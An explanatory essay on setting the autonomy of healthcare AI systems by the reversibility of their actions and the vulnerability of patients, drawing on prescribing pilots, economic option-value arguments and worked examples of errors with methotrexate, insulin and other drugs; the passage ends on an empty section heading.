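# Reversibility and patient vulnerability as criteria for how much autonomy an AI system should have in healthcare

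## What does it mean to give an AI system autonomy in healthcare?

An AI system in healthcare has autonomy to the extent that it may act on a patient's care before a human must approve, step in or check. Some systems have none and only display test results. Highly autonomous systems write prescriptions and send them to pharmacies before any doctor has read them. When health systems and regulators decide how much autonomy to allow for an action, two criteria recur: whether anyone can undo the action if it is wrong, and how vulnerable the patients are.

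In medical ethics, "autonomy" has long meant the patient's right to decide about their own treatment. This section is about the AI system's autonomy, which can increase while the patient's decreases. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), a paper on AI diagnosis in sub-Saharan Africa, defines an autonomous diagnostic agent partly as one whose output no human has to review before someone acts on it. The paper then discusses informed consent, because patients in such a system may not know that an AI was involved. But a patient who understands what the software does and chooses it over a long wait for an appointment is exercising their own autonomy in giving the system more.

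### One task at four levels

Many patients with high blood pressure need their medicine adjusted more than once. A clinician checks the readings, raises the dose or changes the drug, and checks again later. In a February 2026 report, the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a US organisation that evaluates health technology, used this task to distinguish four levels of autonomy.

At the assistive level, a device shows a patient's blood pressure trend, and the clinician decides whether to change anything. A semi-autonomous system analyses the readings and recommends a new dose, but the clinician must approve it. Under supervised autonomy, the AI tells the patient to change the dose, following an approved algorithm, and clinicians intervene only if the case crosses a safety threshold. A fully autonomous system starts and adjusts prescriptions without clinician oversight.

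The largest step on this scale is between semi-autonomous and supervised. Below that step, a clinician decides what to do with the software's output before it affects the patient, whereas above it, the patient may have taken the new dose before any clinician knows about it. According to PHTI, most commercial products are below the step, and many health systems are uneasy about crossing it.

The evidence is also weaker for supervised autonomy than for assistive and semi-autonomous tools. For those tools, PHTI cites randomised trials that found better adherence to treatment guidelines and modest falls in blood pressure. For supervised autonomy, it cites a pilot with no control group, which is weak support for letting software change a prescription because the software gave lifestyle advice and did not set doses.

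PHTI called full autonomy "hypothetical", which was fair in February 2026 but is less so now. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that in October the company Nolla Health began offering AI-written prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels in Utah. The state set aside its law requiring a licensed prescriber. Physicians will still check samples of the prescriptions, so it is debatable whether this counts as full autonomy. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* describes an earlier Utah pilot that covers roughly 190 medicines, including blood-pressure drugs. The AI has less autonomy in that pilot because it only renews what a doctor has already prescribed.

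A US government programme run by the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) aims to develop AI systems that adjust heart medicines without a cardiologist's oversight. The developers must submit their systems within 24 months to the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, according to TechTarget's *ARPA-H selects 6 teams for agentic cardiovascular AI program*.

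In the interviews behind *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), people who work on healthcare AI tended to describe tightly bounded assistance that leaves judgement to humans, and one said, "we don't like autonomy here." In *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) surveyed medical agents, mostly in imaging, and rated them on a three-level scale of assisted, cooperative and fully autonomous operation. They found none that fully reached the highest level.

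### The role left to the human

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sets out a five-level scale for AI agents of every kind. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps and acts through other software, such as a web browser or a patient record. Each level is named after the role that remains for the user. The paper illustrates these roles with a research task, and the right-hand column below applies them to a blood pressure example with a clinician as the user.

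| User's role | What the user does | The blood-pressure task |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for single subtasks | The clinician asks for a summary of the readings, then chooses the dose |
| Collaborator | Shares planning and work with the agent, and can take over at any point | Clinician and agent draft a treatment plan together, and the clinician rewrites the part on dosing |
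| Consultant | Supplies expertise and preferences when the agent asks | The agent plans the treatment and asks whether to raise the dose or add a second drug |
| Approver | Responds when the agent gets stuck, reaches a high-risk state or needs a signature | The agent prepares the dose change and waits for the clinician to sign |
| Observer | Reads the activity log and holds an emergency off switch | The agent changes doses by itself |

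The levels of the two scales do not correspond. A system that needs a clinician's signature for every dose change is semi-autonomous on PHTI's scale, the second of four levels. On Feng and colleagues' scale, a person who signs off on consequential actions is an approver, the fourth of five levels. The levels differ because PHTI classifies a single decision by whether it takes effect without a clinician, while Feng and colleagues classify a whole workflow, in which an agent may take many small steps alone and stop once for a signature. Supervised autonomy also corresponds to the approver level, since the approver is the person an agent turns to in a high-risk state. To judge how autonomous a system is, one therefore needs to know not only that a clinician approves its actions, but also what it did before it asked and what happens if the clinician does nothing.

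Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which for a prescribing app is the patient. An app that asked the patient to confirm each step could therefore rank low on their autonomy scale even if no clinician was involved. The patient's confirmation is worth having, but few patients can recognise a wrong dose.

### Autonomy as a choice

Feng and colleagues' main claim is that an agent's autonomy is a design choice that developers can make separately from its capability (how well it performs). They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user. They hold the model, the tools, the computer and the user's request fixed, and describe the same agent at all five levels. A capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a weaker one can run unattended on a simple, well-bounded job.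 On this view, more autonomy does not make an agent better. PHTI, by contrast, says in its report that realising the full value of AI requires progress towards the upper two levels of its scale.

Others tie autonomy and capability more closely. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reviews a scheme by Morris and colleagues, who suggest that higher levels of autonomy arrive as capability grows. Safin and Balta (2026) object on more practical grounds in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, arguing that the more an agent does alone, the fewer chances a human has to correct its errors, so its designers have to restrict its access to what it can handle reliably. The test that Feng and colleagues themselves propose for measuring autonomy also ties it to capability. An evaluator adds human help round by round until the agent passes a set score, then assigns an autonomy level based on how much help it needed.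 A better model would need less help and so be rated more autonomous.

A narrower claim, stated well in *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), survives these objections. Capability sets a ceiling on what a system could do alone, and the organisation picks a permitted level at or below that ceiling. The paper compares the system to an employee who is fully able to do a task but still has to get approval first.

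Some usage data suggest that AI systems can do more in practice than users allow them to do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long the company's coding agent works before it stops. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest runs (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth, with no jump at each new model, as one would expect if users were gradually letting the models use more of the abilities they already had. However, these figures come from one company and concern software work, and the length of a run is only a rough measure of autonomy.

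### When the clinician looks

In medicine, an AI system's permission to act is mostly a matter of when a clinician reviews the action. Under *prior approval*, a clinician must accept the AI's proposed action before it takes effect. Under *later review*, the AI acts first and a clinician then checks all or a sample of its actions.

Utah's acne pilot moves from physician review before prescriptions go out to review afterward. A physician reviews the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, HealthDay reports. For the next 400 patients, the AI sends prescriptions on its own and a physician reviews them weekly. After that, a physician spot-checks at least 10% once a month. The AI's autonomy rises even if the software stays the same. Participants at the workshop behind PHTI's report compared this kind of progression to the training of junior doctors, who earn independence as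 they show competence.

Checking one in ten of an AI system's prescriptions each month serves a different purpose from having a person approve each one in advance. Up to nine in ten prescriptions get no human review, and the rest may be weeks old when they are checked. The monthly check can reveal a recurring fault, but often too late to help the patient whose prescription exposed it, unless the harm is slow or easy to repair.

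*Escalation* is the third arrangement: the AI hands a case to a clinician when it meets a preset condition. In another Utah pilot, a company called Legion uses AI to renew prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce lists suicidality, severe adverse effects, signs of mania, pregnancy and a request from the patient as triggers for escalation. Safin and Balta contrast escalation with a fixed checkpoint, which stops the agent at the same step every time, regardless of what it has produced. Escalation takes far less of clinicians' time, since most cases never reach them. But it works only when the AI detects the problem. If a patient is pregnant and the questions don't reveal it, the renewal goes through.

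### Why accuracy cannot set the level

One way to set an autonomy level is to measure how often a system is right and let it act alone above some score. The Legion pilot does this in part. Before oversight loosens, reviewing physicians must agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. That allows at most four disagreements in the first batch and nine in the second. Each disagreement lowers the rate equally, whether the physician would have asked one more question or the renewal would have put someone in hospital. Utah evidently did not rely on the rate alone, since it also barred the AI from changing doses and from prescribing whole classes of drugs.

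Suppose two AI systems each make 1,000 decisions and get 2% wrong, so each makes 20 errors. If one chooses acne creams, its errors will most likely cause redness, dryness or peeling, according to Nolla's chief executive. If the other adjusts heart-failure drugs, a single wrong change can cause kidney injury or a disturbed heart rhythm, according to a co-founder of Atman Health (2026), a company in the ARPA-H programme. Both men have a product to sell, but the difference in severity is hard to dispute.

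Part of that contrast is *reversibility*, meaning how fully, easily and quickly someone can undo an action's effects on the patient. Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action, whoever authorises it. A doctor's signature may make a wrong dose less likely, but it doesn't make the dose easier to reverse. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions its models took for business customers and developers looked irreversible. That figure may be a poor guide to healthcare, because nearly half of all the actions were in software engineering, where restoring an earlier version is routine. Even paperwork errors are harder to undo in a hospital. One participant in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* warned that if AI-written histories entered permanent records with no human check, they would at sufficient scale severely affect patients' lives, because an error in the record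 shapes later care.

Harm also depends on who the patient is. Suppose a system makes the same error with two people, raising the dose of a blood-pressure drug too far. One checks her pressure every morning, notices that she feels faint and phones the clinic. The other has dementia and lives alone, and the first sign anyone sees is a fall. *Vulnerability* means a raised chance of being harmed, or a reduced ability to notice, resist or recover from harm. Vulnerability alone does not determine who should get the AI, and participants in PHTI's workshop disagreed about whether lower-risk or higher-risk patients should come first.

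An error rate also means little until it is compared with the care the patient would get without the AI system (the *comparator*). That may be a specialist, a long wait or no care at all. PHTI's participants felt strongly that AI systems should be compared with the care people actually receive, and the report notes that only about half of patients receive the care that guidelines recommend. The comparator is poor for high blood pressure, which is under control in only one in four US patients with the condition, although effective and mostly inexpensive drugs exist.

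Much of that failure consists of *errors of omission*, harm from inaction such as a missed diagnosis or a dose that nobody raised. Testing the AI's own decisions will not reveal these errors, because they happen to patients whom no one is treating properly. Atman Health says that in major registries only about 1% of eligible heart-failure patients were on target doses of at least three of the four main drug classes. ARPA-H puts preventable deaths from cardiovascular disease at more than 200,000 a year in the United States, and lists delayed dose adjustment among the results of relying on scarce specialists. How many of those deaths an AI system could prevent is unknown, and ARPA-H has reason to stress the total because it is launching a programme. Still, requiring a clinician's approval for every dose change can harm patients by delaying treatment where there are too few clinicians to give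 it.

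## Why should it matter whether an action can be undone?

An irreversible choice calls for more caution than a reversible one if the person choosing expects to know more later. Economists developed this argument in the 1970s for decisions about forests and roads. It also supports having a clinician approve some of an AI system's actions in advance, but only where approval prevents more harm than it causes.

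### The value of keeping options open

Suppose a government must decide whether to keep an ancient redwood forest or open it to logging, and does not yet know what the forest is worth. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued that the government should subtract something from the expected benefits of logging, because logging destroys the option of keeping the forest. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He showed that planners who replace each uncertain quantity with its average will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are not averse to risk, a result economists call the irreversibility effect.

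The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, illustrates this reasoning with numbers. A government can clear a forest for farming now or wait to find out how valuable the forest is. If the forest proves valuable, keeping it for good is worth 320 in total, and clearing it later is worth 140. If it proves ordinary, keeping it is worth 60, and clearing it later is still worth 140.

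Suppose the two outcomes are equally likely and clearing the forest immediately is worth 200. A government that had to decide today would clear the forest, because preserving it is worth only 190 on average. But a government that waits until it learns whether the forest is valuable or ordinary can keep it in the first case and clear it in the second. That is worth 230 on average, 30 more than clearing it now. If the government would learn nothing by waiting, the best it could get from waiting is 190, and it should clear the forest now.

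So the argument requires uncertainty, an irreversible option, a chance to learn and a delay that does little enough harm. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, says investors should commit to an irreversible project only when postponing it would cost more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting. Prior approval is a short delay of this kind. When an AI proposes a dose, holding the dose back gives a clinician time to spot something the AI missed.

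The value of keeping an option open varies widely. The OECD describes a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica in which option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, respondents valued a year's delay to learn more at over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. Healthcare may resemble the Costa Rican case, since a bad estimate of the harm from a wrong dose could easily matter more than any refinement in how we account for reversibility.

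People seem to reason this way. The laboratory experiment in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) strongly supported Henry's prediction that people who expect more information take positions that are easier to reverse. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised but fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits now for benefits later.

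### Irreversible harm and precaution

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein took up the argument in his work on precaution. Many environmental laws and treaties single out irreversible harm. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, for instance, scientific uncertainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against "serious or irreversible damage". In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) argues that such texts define irreversibility poorly, and he identifies two concerns within the idea.

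One reason is option value. When regulators do not know how large or likely a loss will be, they should pay a premium to freeze the status quo, so that they can still prevent the loss as new information comes in (Sunstein, 2018, *Irreparability as Irreversibility*).

The other concern is that some losses have no substitute. People who call a species' extinction irreversible mean partly that nothing else, including money, could make up for it. Medicine raises both concerns, and Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, lists medical practice among the fields where the concept plays a large role. Preventing a hundred rashes does not make up for a patient going blind. Yet Sunstein does not conclude that such losses are infinitely bad. People accept trade-offs even over their children's safety, taking some precautions and not others.

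### Comparing expected harms

How much extra caution is worthwhile depends on what it achieves, and a short calculation can show this for prior approval. Suppose an AI system is about to change a patient's dose, and the chance that the change is wrong is *p*. If it is wrong, there is a chance *d* that someone notices and undoes it in time. Even then, the patient suffers some harm, *h*, perhaps a few days of dizziness. Otherwise, the patient suffers a larger harm, *H*.

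The average harm from an error is then *d·h* + (1 − *d*)·*H*. Multiplying by the chance of an error gives the expected harm each time the AI acts alone:

*p*[*d·h* + (1 − *d*)·*H*]

Prior approval removes part of that harm. If clinicians catch a share *r* of the errors before they take effect, approval saves *r* times the expected harm. It also has a cost, *c*, which covers the clinician's time and the effect of the delay on the patient, measured in the same units as the harm. So approval is worth having when

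*c* < *r·p*·[*d·h* + (1 − *d*)·*H*]

The values below are illustrative and do not describe any real system.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the AI's action is wrong | 0.02 |
| *h* | Harm if someone undoes the error in time | 1 |
| *H* | Harm if nobody does | 100 |
| *r* | Share of errors that clinicians catch in advance | 0.5 |
| *c* | Cost of approval per action | 0.2 |

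Suppose someone nearly always catches and undoes an action's errors in time, so that *d* is 0.95. The average error does 5.95 units of harm, and approval prevents 0.5 × 0.02 × 5.95, or about 0.06 units per action. That is less than the burden of getting approval, which is 0.2, so the AI should act without prior approval. Now suppose the software is just as accurate but *d* is only 0.2. The average error does 80.2 units of harm, and approval prevents about 0.80 units per action, four times its burden. With these numbers, prior approval is worthwhile when *d* is below about 0.81.

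If nobody could ever correct an error, the expected harm per action would be *p·H*, or 2 units here. The chance of correction reduces it by *p·d·*(*H* − *h*), or 1.88 units when *d* is 0.95 and 0.40 when *d* is 0.2. This reduction is the option value from the forest example, and as in that example, the option is worthless unless somebody learns something in time to use it. Even if a drug has a perfect antidote, *d* is close to zero when the patient lives alone and nobody knows that the dose was wrong.

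Each of these quantities is hard to estimate. How often clinicians catch errors has to be measured, and the same error can have a different *d* and *H* in a more vulnerable patient. The ratio of *H* to *h* also involves a value judgement, to which Sunstein's point about losses without substitutes applies. Someone who thinks that losing a kidney is far more than 100 times as bad as a few dizzy days should use a larger *H*. Once *H* passes about 380, approval is worthwhile even when *d* is 0.95. The result therefore depends heavily on how bad we judge blindness or death to be, which the calculation cannot determine.

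### Is reversibility just severity?

A sceptic could say that only the size of the harm matters, and that people care about reversibility because permanent harms tend to be bad ones. Sunstein accepts much of this. He notes that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, yet nobody proposes special precautions against it. Similarly, US courts require a claimant seeking a preliminary injunction, an order that stops an activity until a case is decided, to show that the harm would be serious as well as irreparable. On this interpretation, irreversibility is "a kind of amplifier" of severity.

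Permanence alone is also not enough under the formula. The following four cases, which use the earlier values of *p*, *h*, *r* and *c*, show that severity alone is not enough either.

| Action | *d* | *H* | Approval saves | Worth a cost of 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm if uncorrected, usually corrected | 0.95 | 100 | 0.06 | No |
| Serious harm if uncorrected, seldom corrected | 0.2 | 100 | 0.80 | Yes |
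| Trivial harm, never corrected | 0 | 2 | 0.02 | No |
| Very grave harm if uncorrected, almost always corrected | 0.99 | 1,000 | 0.11 | No |

Approval saves about seven times as much for the serious harm that people seldom correct as for the very grave harm. A regulator who ranked these actions by their worst outcome would still put the very grave harm first and require approval for it. The last row should still worry a regulator because it relies on an estimate of 0.99. If the true figure is 0.95, approval saves about 0.51 and becomes worthwhile.

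The sceptic can reply that the expression in square brackets is simply expected severity, allowing for the chance of correction. That is right, so reversibility should not be counted again on top of the calculation. It is still worth assessing separately because it affects which safeguard will work. Prior approval stops some errors from reaching the patient. Later review leaves the number of errors unchanged and helps the patient concerned only by raising *d*.

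Suppose a nurse checks each dose change the next morning, which raises *d* from 0.2 to 0.6. This reduces expected harm by 0.02 × 0.4 × 99, or about 0.79 per action, almost exactly as much as prior approval did. Later review could then replace prior approval if it was cheaper or caused less delay. But if an error does all its damage within an hour, the nurse's check does not raise *d*. A next-day check may therefore protect patients from one action but not from another with the same expected harm.

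### Is every action irreversible?

Every action is irreversible if we describe it narrowly enough, as exactly what was done and when, because time runs in one direction. A patient who takes the wrong tablet for a week and feels sick will always have had that week. Sunstein makes the same point about a couple's holiday in Greece, since they cannot spend those days again doing something else. Irreversibility in this sense is no use for sorting actions, because it applies to all of them.

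His answer is to treat reversibility as a continuum and ask how much it would take to restore the earlier state. The OECD likewise writes of "many gradations of irreversibility", and gives the example of a cleared forest that grows back looking much like the old one but with a different ecology. The formula allows for these gradations through *h*, the harm that remains even when someone catches and corrects the error. The sick week is part of *h*. If *h* is nearly as large as *H*, undoing the action achieves little, and it would be misleading to call it reversible.

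*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, defines reversibility as how far an effect would fade by itself or how far people could reverse it if they tried. A mild rash from a cream may clear up once the patient stops using it, but dangerously low blood sugar needs someone to act. The difference matters for an AI system because an effect that fades by itself will do so even if nobody notices it, provided the AI does not repeat the action.

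A developer could still manipulate the description by calling a prescription reversible because the software can cancel it, even though cancelling it does nothing for a patient who has already swallowed the tablets. The effect on the patient must be reversible. This requirement narrows the dispute, but a health system that wants simple categories must still choose where on the continuum to draw its lines.

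### When waiting does the lasting harm

Holding back often isn't the safe choice, although the argument so far treats it as one. Sunstein (2002) objects in *The Paralyzing Principle* that a strict precautionary principle forbids every step that carries a risk, including doing nothing. The OECD similarly notes that in climate policy, money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered, but warming may be irreversible too, so an analyst has to count the damage that builds up during any delay.

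In healthcare, that damage belongs in *c*. The earlier value of 0.2 suits a clinician who signs quickly and a patient who can wait. Suppose instead that approval takes three weeks, and that for one patient in 100 the delay leads to a heart attack or other lasting harm of size 100 that prompt treatment would have prevented. The delay adds 0.01 × 100, or 1 unit, to *c*, raising it to 1.2. Approval still saves only 0.80, even for the action that people seldom correct in time. Requiring approval would now do more harm than good, even though the AI's errors are no easier to undo than before.

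The example rules out a general presumption that an irreversible action must wait, but it doesn't show that the AI should act alone. Faster approval might be better than both options, since a clinician who signs within a day removes most of the delay and still catches half the errors.

US environmental law went through a similar change, as Sunstein recounts. Some appeals courts used to presume that environmental damage was irreparable, and they usually granted an injunction unless the injunction itself would cause irreparable damage. Barring the use of a logging road, for example, could prevent crews from removing diseased trees and let the infection spread through the forest. In 1987 the Supreme Court rejected the presumption and told courts to weigh the harms on both sides, but added that the balance would usually favour an injunction if environmental injury was likely.

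A firm rule still has advantages. Sunstein notes that regulators may want to bind themselves in advance to protect against interest groups, short-sightedness and weakness of will. A company that wants its AI to act alone has an incentive to estimate *p* low and *d* high. A rule that no irreversible action goes ahead without a clinician would leave less room for such estimates. But the rule would also apply to the patient who has a heart attack during the three-week wait. Sunstein also warns that the burden of keeping options open may fall mostly on those least able to bear it.

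### Learning from errors

The calculation assumes that we know the error rate, but we don't for a new system, and using a best guess can lead to the mistake that Henry described. Suppose nine in ten new systems get 1% of their decisions wrong and the tenth gets 11% wrong. The average is still 2%, but a clinic does not know which kind it has bought.

For an action with a *d* of 0.85, approval saves about 0.16 per action at the average error rate, slightly less than its cost of 0.2, so a clinic that used the average would skip it. If the clinic instead required approval for the first 100 actions, it would lose about 4 units on average. Clinicians who catch half the errors would find at most one in a typical good system and five or six in a typical bad one, which is usually enough to tell the two apart. If the system is bad, keeping approval in place for the next 1,000 patients saves a net total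 of about 670 units. The chance that the system is bad is one in ten, so the expected gain is about 67 units, compared with the initial loss of about 4. This supports staged review like that in Utah's prescribing pilots, where physicians check the early cases most closely.

When errors are easy to undo, a clinic can learn the same thing without prior approval by letting the AI act and checking its decisions afterwards. A bad system would make about 11 errors in its first 100 actions. Before the clinic finds the fault, those errors would do about 65 units of harm if *d* is 0.95 and about 880 if *d* is 0.2. Patients therefore suffer more than 13 times as much harm when errors are hard to correct, although the clinic learns no more.

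Reversibility protects future patients as well as the patient affected by an error. This matters especially for software, because a fault in one version can recur in every similar patient at every clinic that uses that version. Once the developer finds the fault, a single update may correct it everywhere.

The argument depends on someone checking for errors. A mild effect that fades in a few days may never lead to a complaint, so a clinic that waited for complaints could mistake a bad system for a good one. Success at one task may also reveal little about ability at another. A thousand correct acne prescriptions are weak evidence that a system can adjust heart-failure drugs. A regulator who extended its autonomy on that basis would find out how well it does the new task through errors that are much harder to undo.

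The health system must also be able to act on what it learns. In a case that Sunstein discusses, Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, argued that officials are less willing to abandon a nearly finished project than one they have just begun, even if the environmental review turns out badly. Giving an AI system autonomy could be similarly hard to reverse. A clinic that has reassigned the staff who used to approve prescriptions cannot immediately bring back prior approval, so it may keep a faulty system running while it looks for staff.

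## When can a clinical action be undone in practice?

People who call a clinical action reversible may mean that someone can delete the software entry or stop the treatment, or that the patient can return to their earlier state of health. An action can be reversible in one of these senses but not in another. For example, a prescriber may be able to delete a drug order in seconds even after the drug has irreparably damaged the patient's organs.

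### One order, cancelled at three points

Methotrexate is a drug for rheumatoid arthritis and psoriasis that patients take once a week, usually 7.5 to 25 mg at a time. Taking the same tablets every day can shut down the bone marrow and kill the patient. An AI system that renews prescriptions could order 10 mg a day instead of 10 mg a week.

If someone spots the mistake before the pharmacy dispenses anything, cancelling the order fully undoes it. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* reports that, of 21.4 million orders from 2018, clinicians retracted about 386,000 within half an hour. In 12,353 cases they retracted a drug order and entered it again with a different frequency, the same type of error as in the methotrexate example. Many of the other retracted orders may not have been errors. Still, the figures suggest that hospitals rely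 heavily on people rechecking what they have just typed, and an AI acting alone needs some substitute for that.

The pharmacy keeps its own copy of the order, so a cancellation in the clinic's software may not reach the pharmacy. *CancelRx Case Study* cites a 2003 study in which pharmacies later dispensed 5% of the medicines that clinicians had stopped. US clinics can now send pharmacies an electronic cancellation, called CancelRx. *Impact of CancelRx on discontinuation of controlled substance prescriptions* cites two studies in which it worked 92.4% and 93% of the time, which leaves about one cancellation in 14 that somebody has to follow up by phone.

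If the patient has taken three doses of methotrexate, stopping the drug prevents a fourth but doesn't remove the three already in the body. *Potentially life-threatening oral methotrexate dosing errors reported in Australian hospitals* (Cairns, Brown and Buckley, 2018) describes an elderly patient who received 10 mg on three consecutive days and died eight days later of an infection, with too few white blood cells to fight it. Doctors have an antidote, leucovorin, which helps most when given early. The patient in *Atypical Vesicular Skin Eruption Following a Low-Dose Methotrexate Dosing Error* took 15 mg on five consecutive days and was treated promptly. That patient developed mouth sores and a blistering rash, but the bone marrow was largely unharmed.

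Leucovorin, the antidote to methotrexate, may not help once organs have failed. *A Rapidly Fatal Case of Low-Dose Methotrexate Toxicity* (Shaikh, Sardar and colleagues, 2018) describes an 82-year-old woman who arrived at hospital with mouth ulcers, bleeding, very low blood counts and acute kidney failure. Doctors gave her leucovorin, transfusions and a form of dialysis, but she died on her sixth day there. She had not taken the drug daily by mistake. She had been taking an ordinary dose of 7.5 mg a week, but her kidneys were already severely diseased.

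Some harms lie between these cases because they pass, but nobody can make them pass on demand. *No going back?* (Pugh, 2019) distinguishes two senses of reversibility in discussing deep brain stimulation, a treatment with implanted electrodes that doctors can switch off. An effect is reversible in the weaker sense if it isn't permanent, and in the "full-blooded" sense only if someone can also control when the earlier state returns. A cold is reversible only in the weaker sense. So is marrow failure from methotrexate. The marrow usually recovers within weeks, but the patient can die before it does.

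Stopping a treatment can also cause harm. One test case for language models in *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) describes a patient who has taken 6 mg of alprazolam, a sedative, every day for three years. Stopping suddenly could cause seizures. If an AI system wrongly renewed that prescription, cancelling the renewal abruptly would be a second and perhaps worse error.

### Reversibility as a property of the tool

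Safin and Balta, whose examples come from public administration, treat reversibility as a property of the tools an AI agent can use. They sort these tools into five levels of "agency", meaning how much the agent can perceive and affect, based on what each tool does and how hard its results are to reverse in practice. Drafts, pending records and editable fields belong to level four because they are easy to correct. Final submissions, payments and changes to an authoritative record belong to level five.

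The scheme keeps reversibility separate from the question of who approved the action, and it shows that engineers can build in some reversibility. With what Safin and Balta call write staging, the agent's output stays a draft until a separate step commits it. A hospital could hold an AI's orders for two hours before they reached the pharmacy, and cancelling an order during that time would fully undo it. The delay would do almost no harm to a patient on a weekly drug, but it could be disastrous for one who needs antibiotics urgently.

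Rollback is difficult even inside software. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: a full record of that state exists, the agent or person who acted can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A prescription fails the last condition as soon as a pharmacist fills it. The paper's experiments also show that restoring a saved file can erase work someone else has done since. In a hospital, restoring yesterday's version of a patient's record could delete an allergy entry that a nurse added this morning.

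Waghmare and Sufi graded 536 software tools for reversibility. Sufi later regraded 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions. His grades matched the originals in only 75 cases, and in 67 of the other 73 he rated the tool as harder to undo. Many agents also have no means of rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in 27 and a way to reverse effects outside the system, such as a payment, in even fewer.

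Whether a clinical action can be undone depends on the patient's body as well as the AI agent's tools. *Revisable by Design* (2026) treats the share of a task's actions that an agent can roll back as fixed by its tools, so developers can work it out before the agent starts. But an order for 10 mg of methotrexate is the same tool call for every patient, and patients respond differently. *A decade of Australian methotrexate dosing errors* (Cairns, Brown and colleagues, 2016), a study of coroners' records and poisons centres across Australia, found seven people who died after taking the drug for between 3 and 10 consecutive days, while a few others took it daily for weeks before going to hospital. Genes, kidney function and hydration may explain the difference. Reversibility also changes from day to day, since an order can be fully undone before the drug is dispensed but perhaps not at all a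 week later.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) offers a better rule for medicine, which is to state whether an action's consequences can be undone, and not only whether the command can. Under that rule, a developer who calls a prescribing tool reversible must say for which patients this is true and for how long.

### What sets the correction window

To correct an error, someone has to notice it, reach the patient and apply a remedy that works, all before the harm becomes lasting. The time available (the *correction window*) depends on how fast the harm develops. Whether anyone corrects the error in that time depends on who is monitoring the patient, whether the patient can report symptoms and how close the remedy is.

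The window for undoing a mistaken daily order of methotrexate can be as short as three days. In public hospitals in New South Wales, staff reported 63 daily orders that someone caught before three days had passed. Pharmacy staff caught the error in 24 of the 29 cases where the reports recorded who did. Some hospitals have no pharmacist working at weekends, and Cairns and colleagues warn that a patient there could receive doses on Friday, Saturday and Sunday before the pharmacy learns of the order on Monday. An AI system that prescribed seven days a week in such a hospital would have no pharmacist checking its orders every weekend.

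Patients can sometimes notice the harm themselves. Mouth ulcers are an early effect of methotrexate and marrow failure is a later one (Gonzalez-Ibarra, Eivaz-Mohammadi et al., 2014, *Methotrexate Induced Pancytopenia*), so a patient who knows this has time to act on the warning. Yet only one of the 29 catches in New South Wales was by a patient.

Insulin works much faster. A rapid-acting dose begins to lower blood sugar in about 15 minutes and peaks within an hour or two, so a large overdose can cause confusion, seizures or death the same day. The remedy is sugar, which most people have at home, but low blood sugar clouds the judgement a person needs to get it, and someone who is asleep may notice nothing. A glucose sensor with an alarm helps a great deal, and automated insulin pumps rely on a sensor.

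Dosing errors with blood-pressure tablets are easier to undo. Many of these drugs take days to reach their full effect, too high a dose often makes people dizzy when they stand up, and a home monitor will show the fall in pressure. Reducing the dose usually corrects the problem within days. But a dizzy patient may fall and break a hip before anyone reduces it, and some of these drugs can raise potassium or strain the kidneys without causing symptoms, so that only a blood test will reveal the harm.

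Anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots, can cause permanent harm even when they have an antidote. Too much warfarin, for example, builds up over days, and a routine blood test detects it. Vitamin K or clotting factors can reverse the drug's effect within hours or less, but they can't repair the damage from a haemorrhage in the brain. Too low a dose is harder to catch because the patient feels well until a clot forms, and the first sign may be a stroke.

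A hospital can reverse a mistaken discharge by readmitting the patient, but how long it has to do so depends on the illness it missed, perhaps hours for internal bleeding and days for pneumonia. Discharge is unusual because it also ends the nursing and monitoring that would have revealed the error. Correction then depends on the patient or a relative recognising the problem and being able to get back to the hospital.

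Of these five cases, a missed cancer often leaves the most time for correction but is the least likely to be corrected in that time. The tumour may take months or years to become incurable, but the clinic has told the patient that the scan is clear, so nobody looks again until symptoms appear or the next scan is due. In breast screening, that is usually one to three years later. A second reader who found the tumour within a week would prevent nearly all of that delay. So although insulin can kill within hours, an insulin dose with a working alarm may be easier to correct than a misread scan.

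### When doing nothing closes the window

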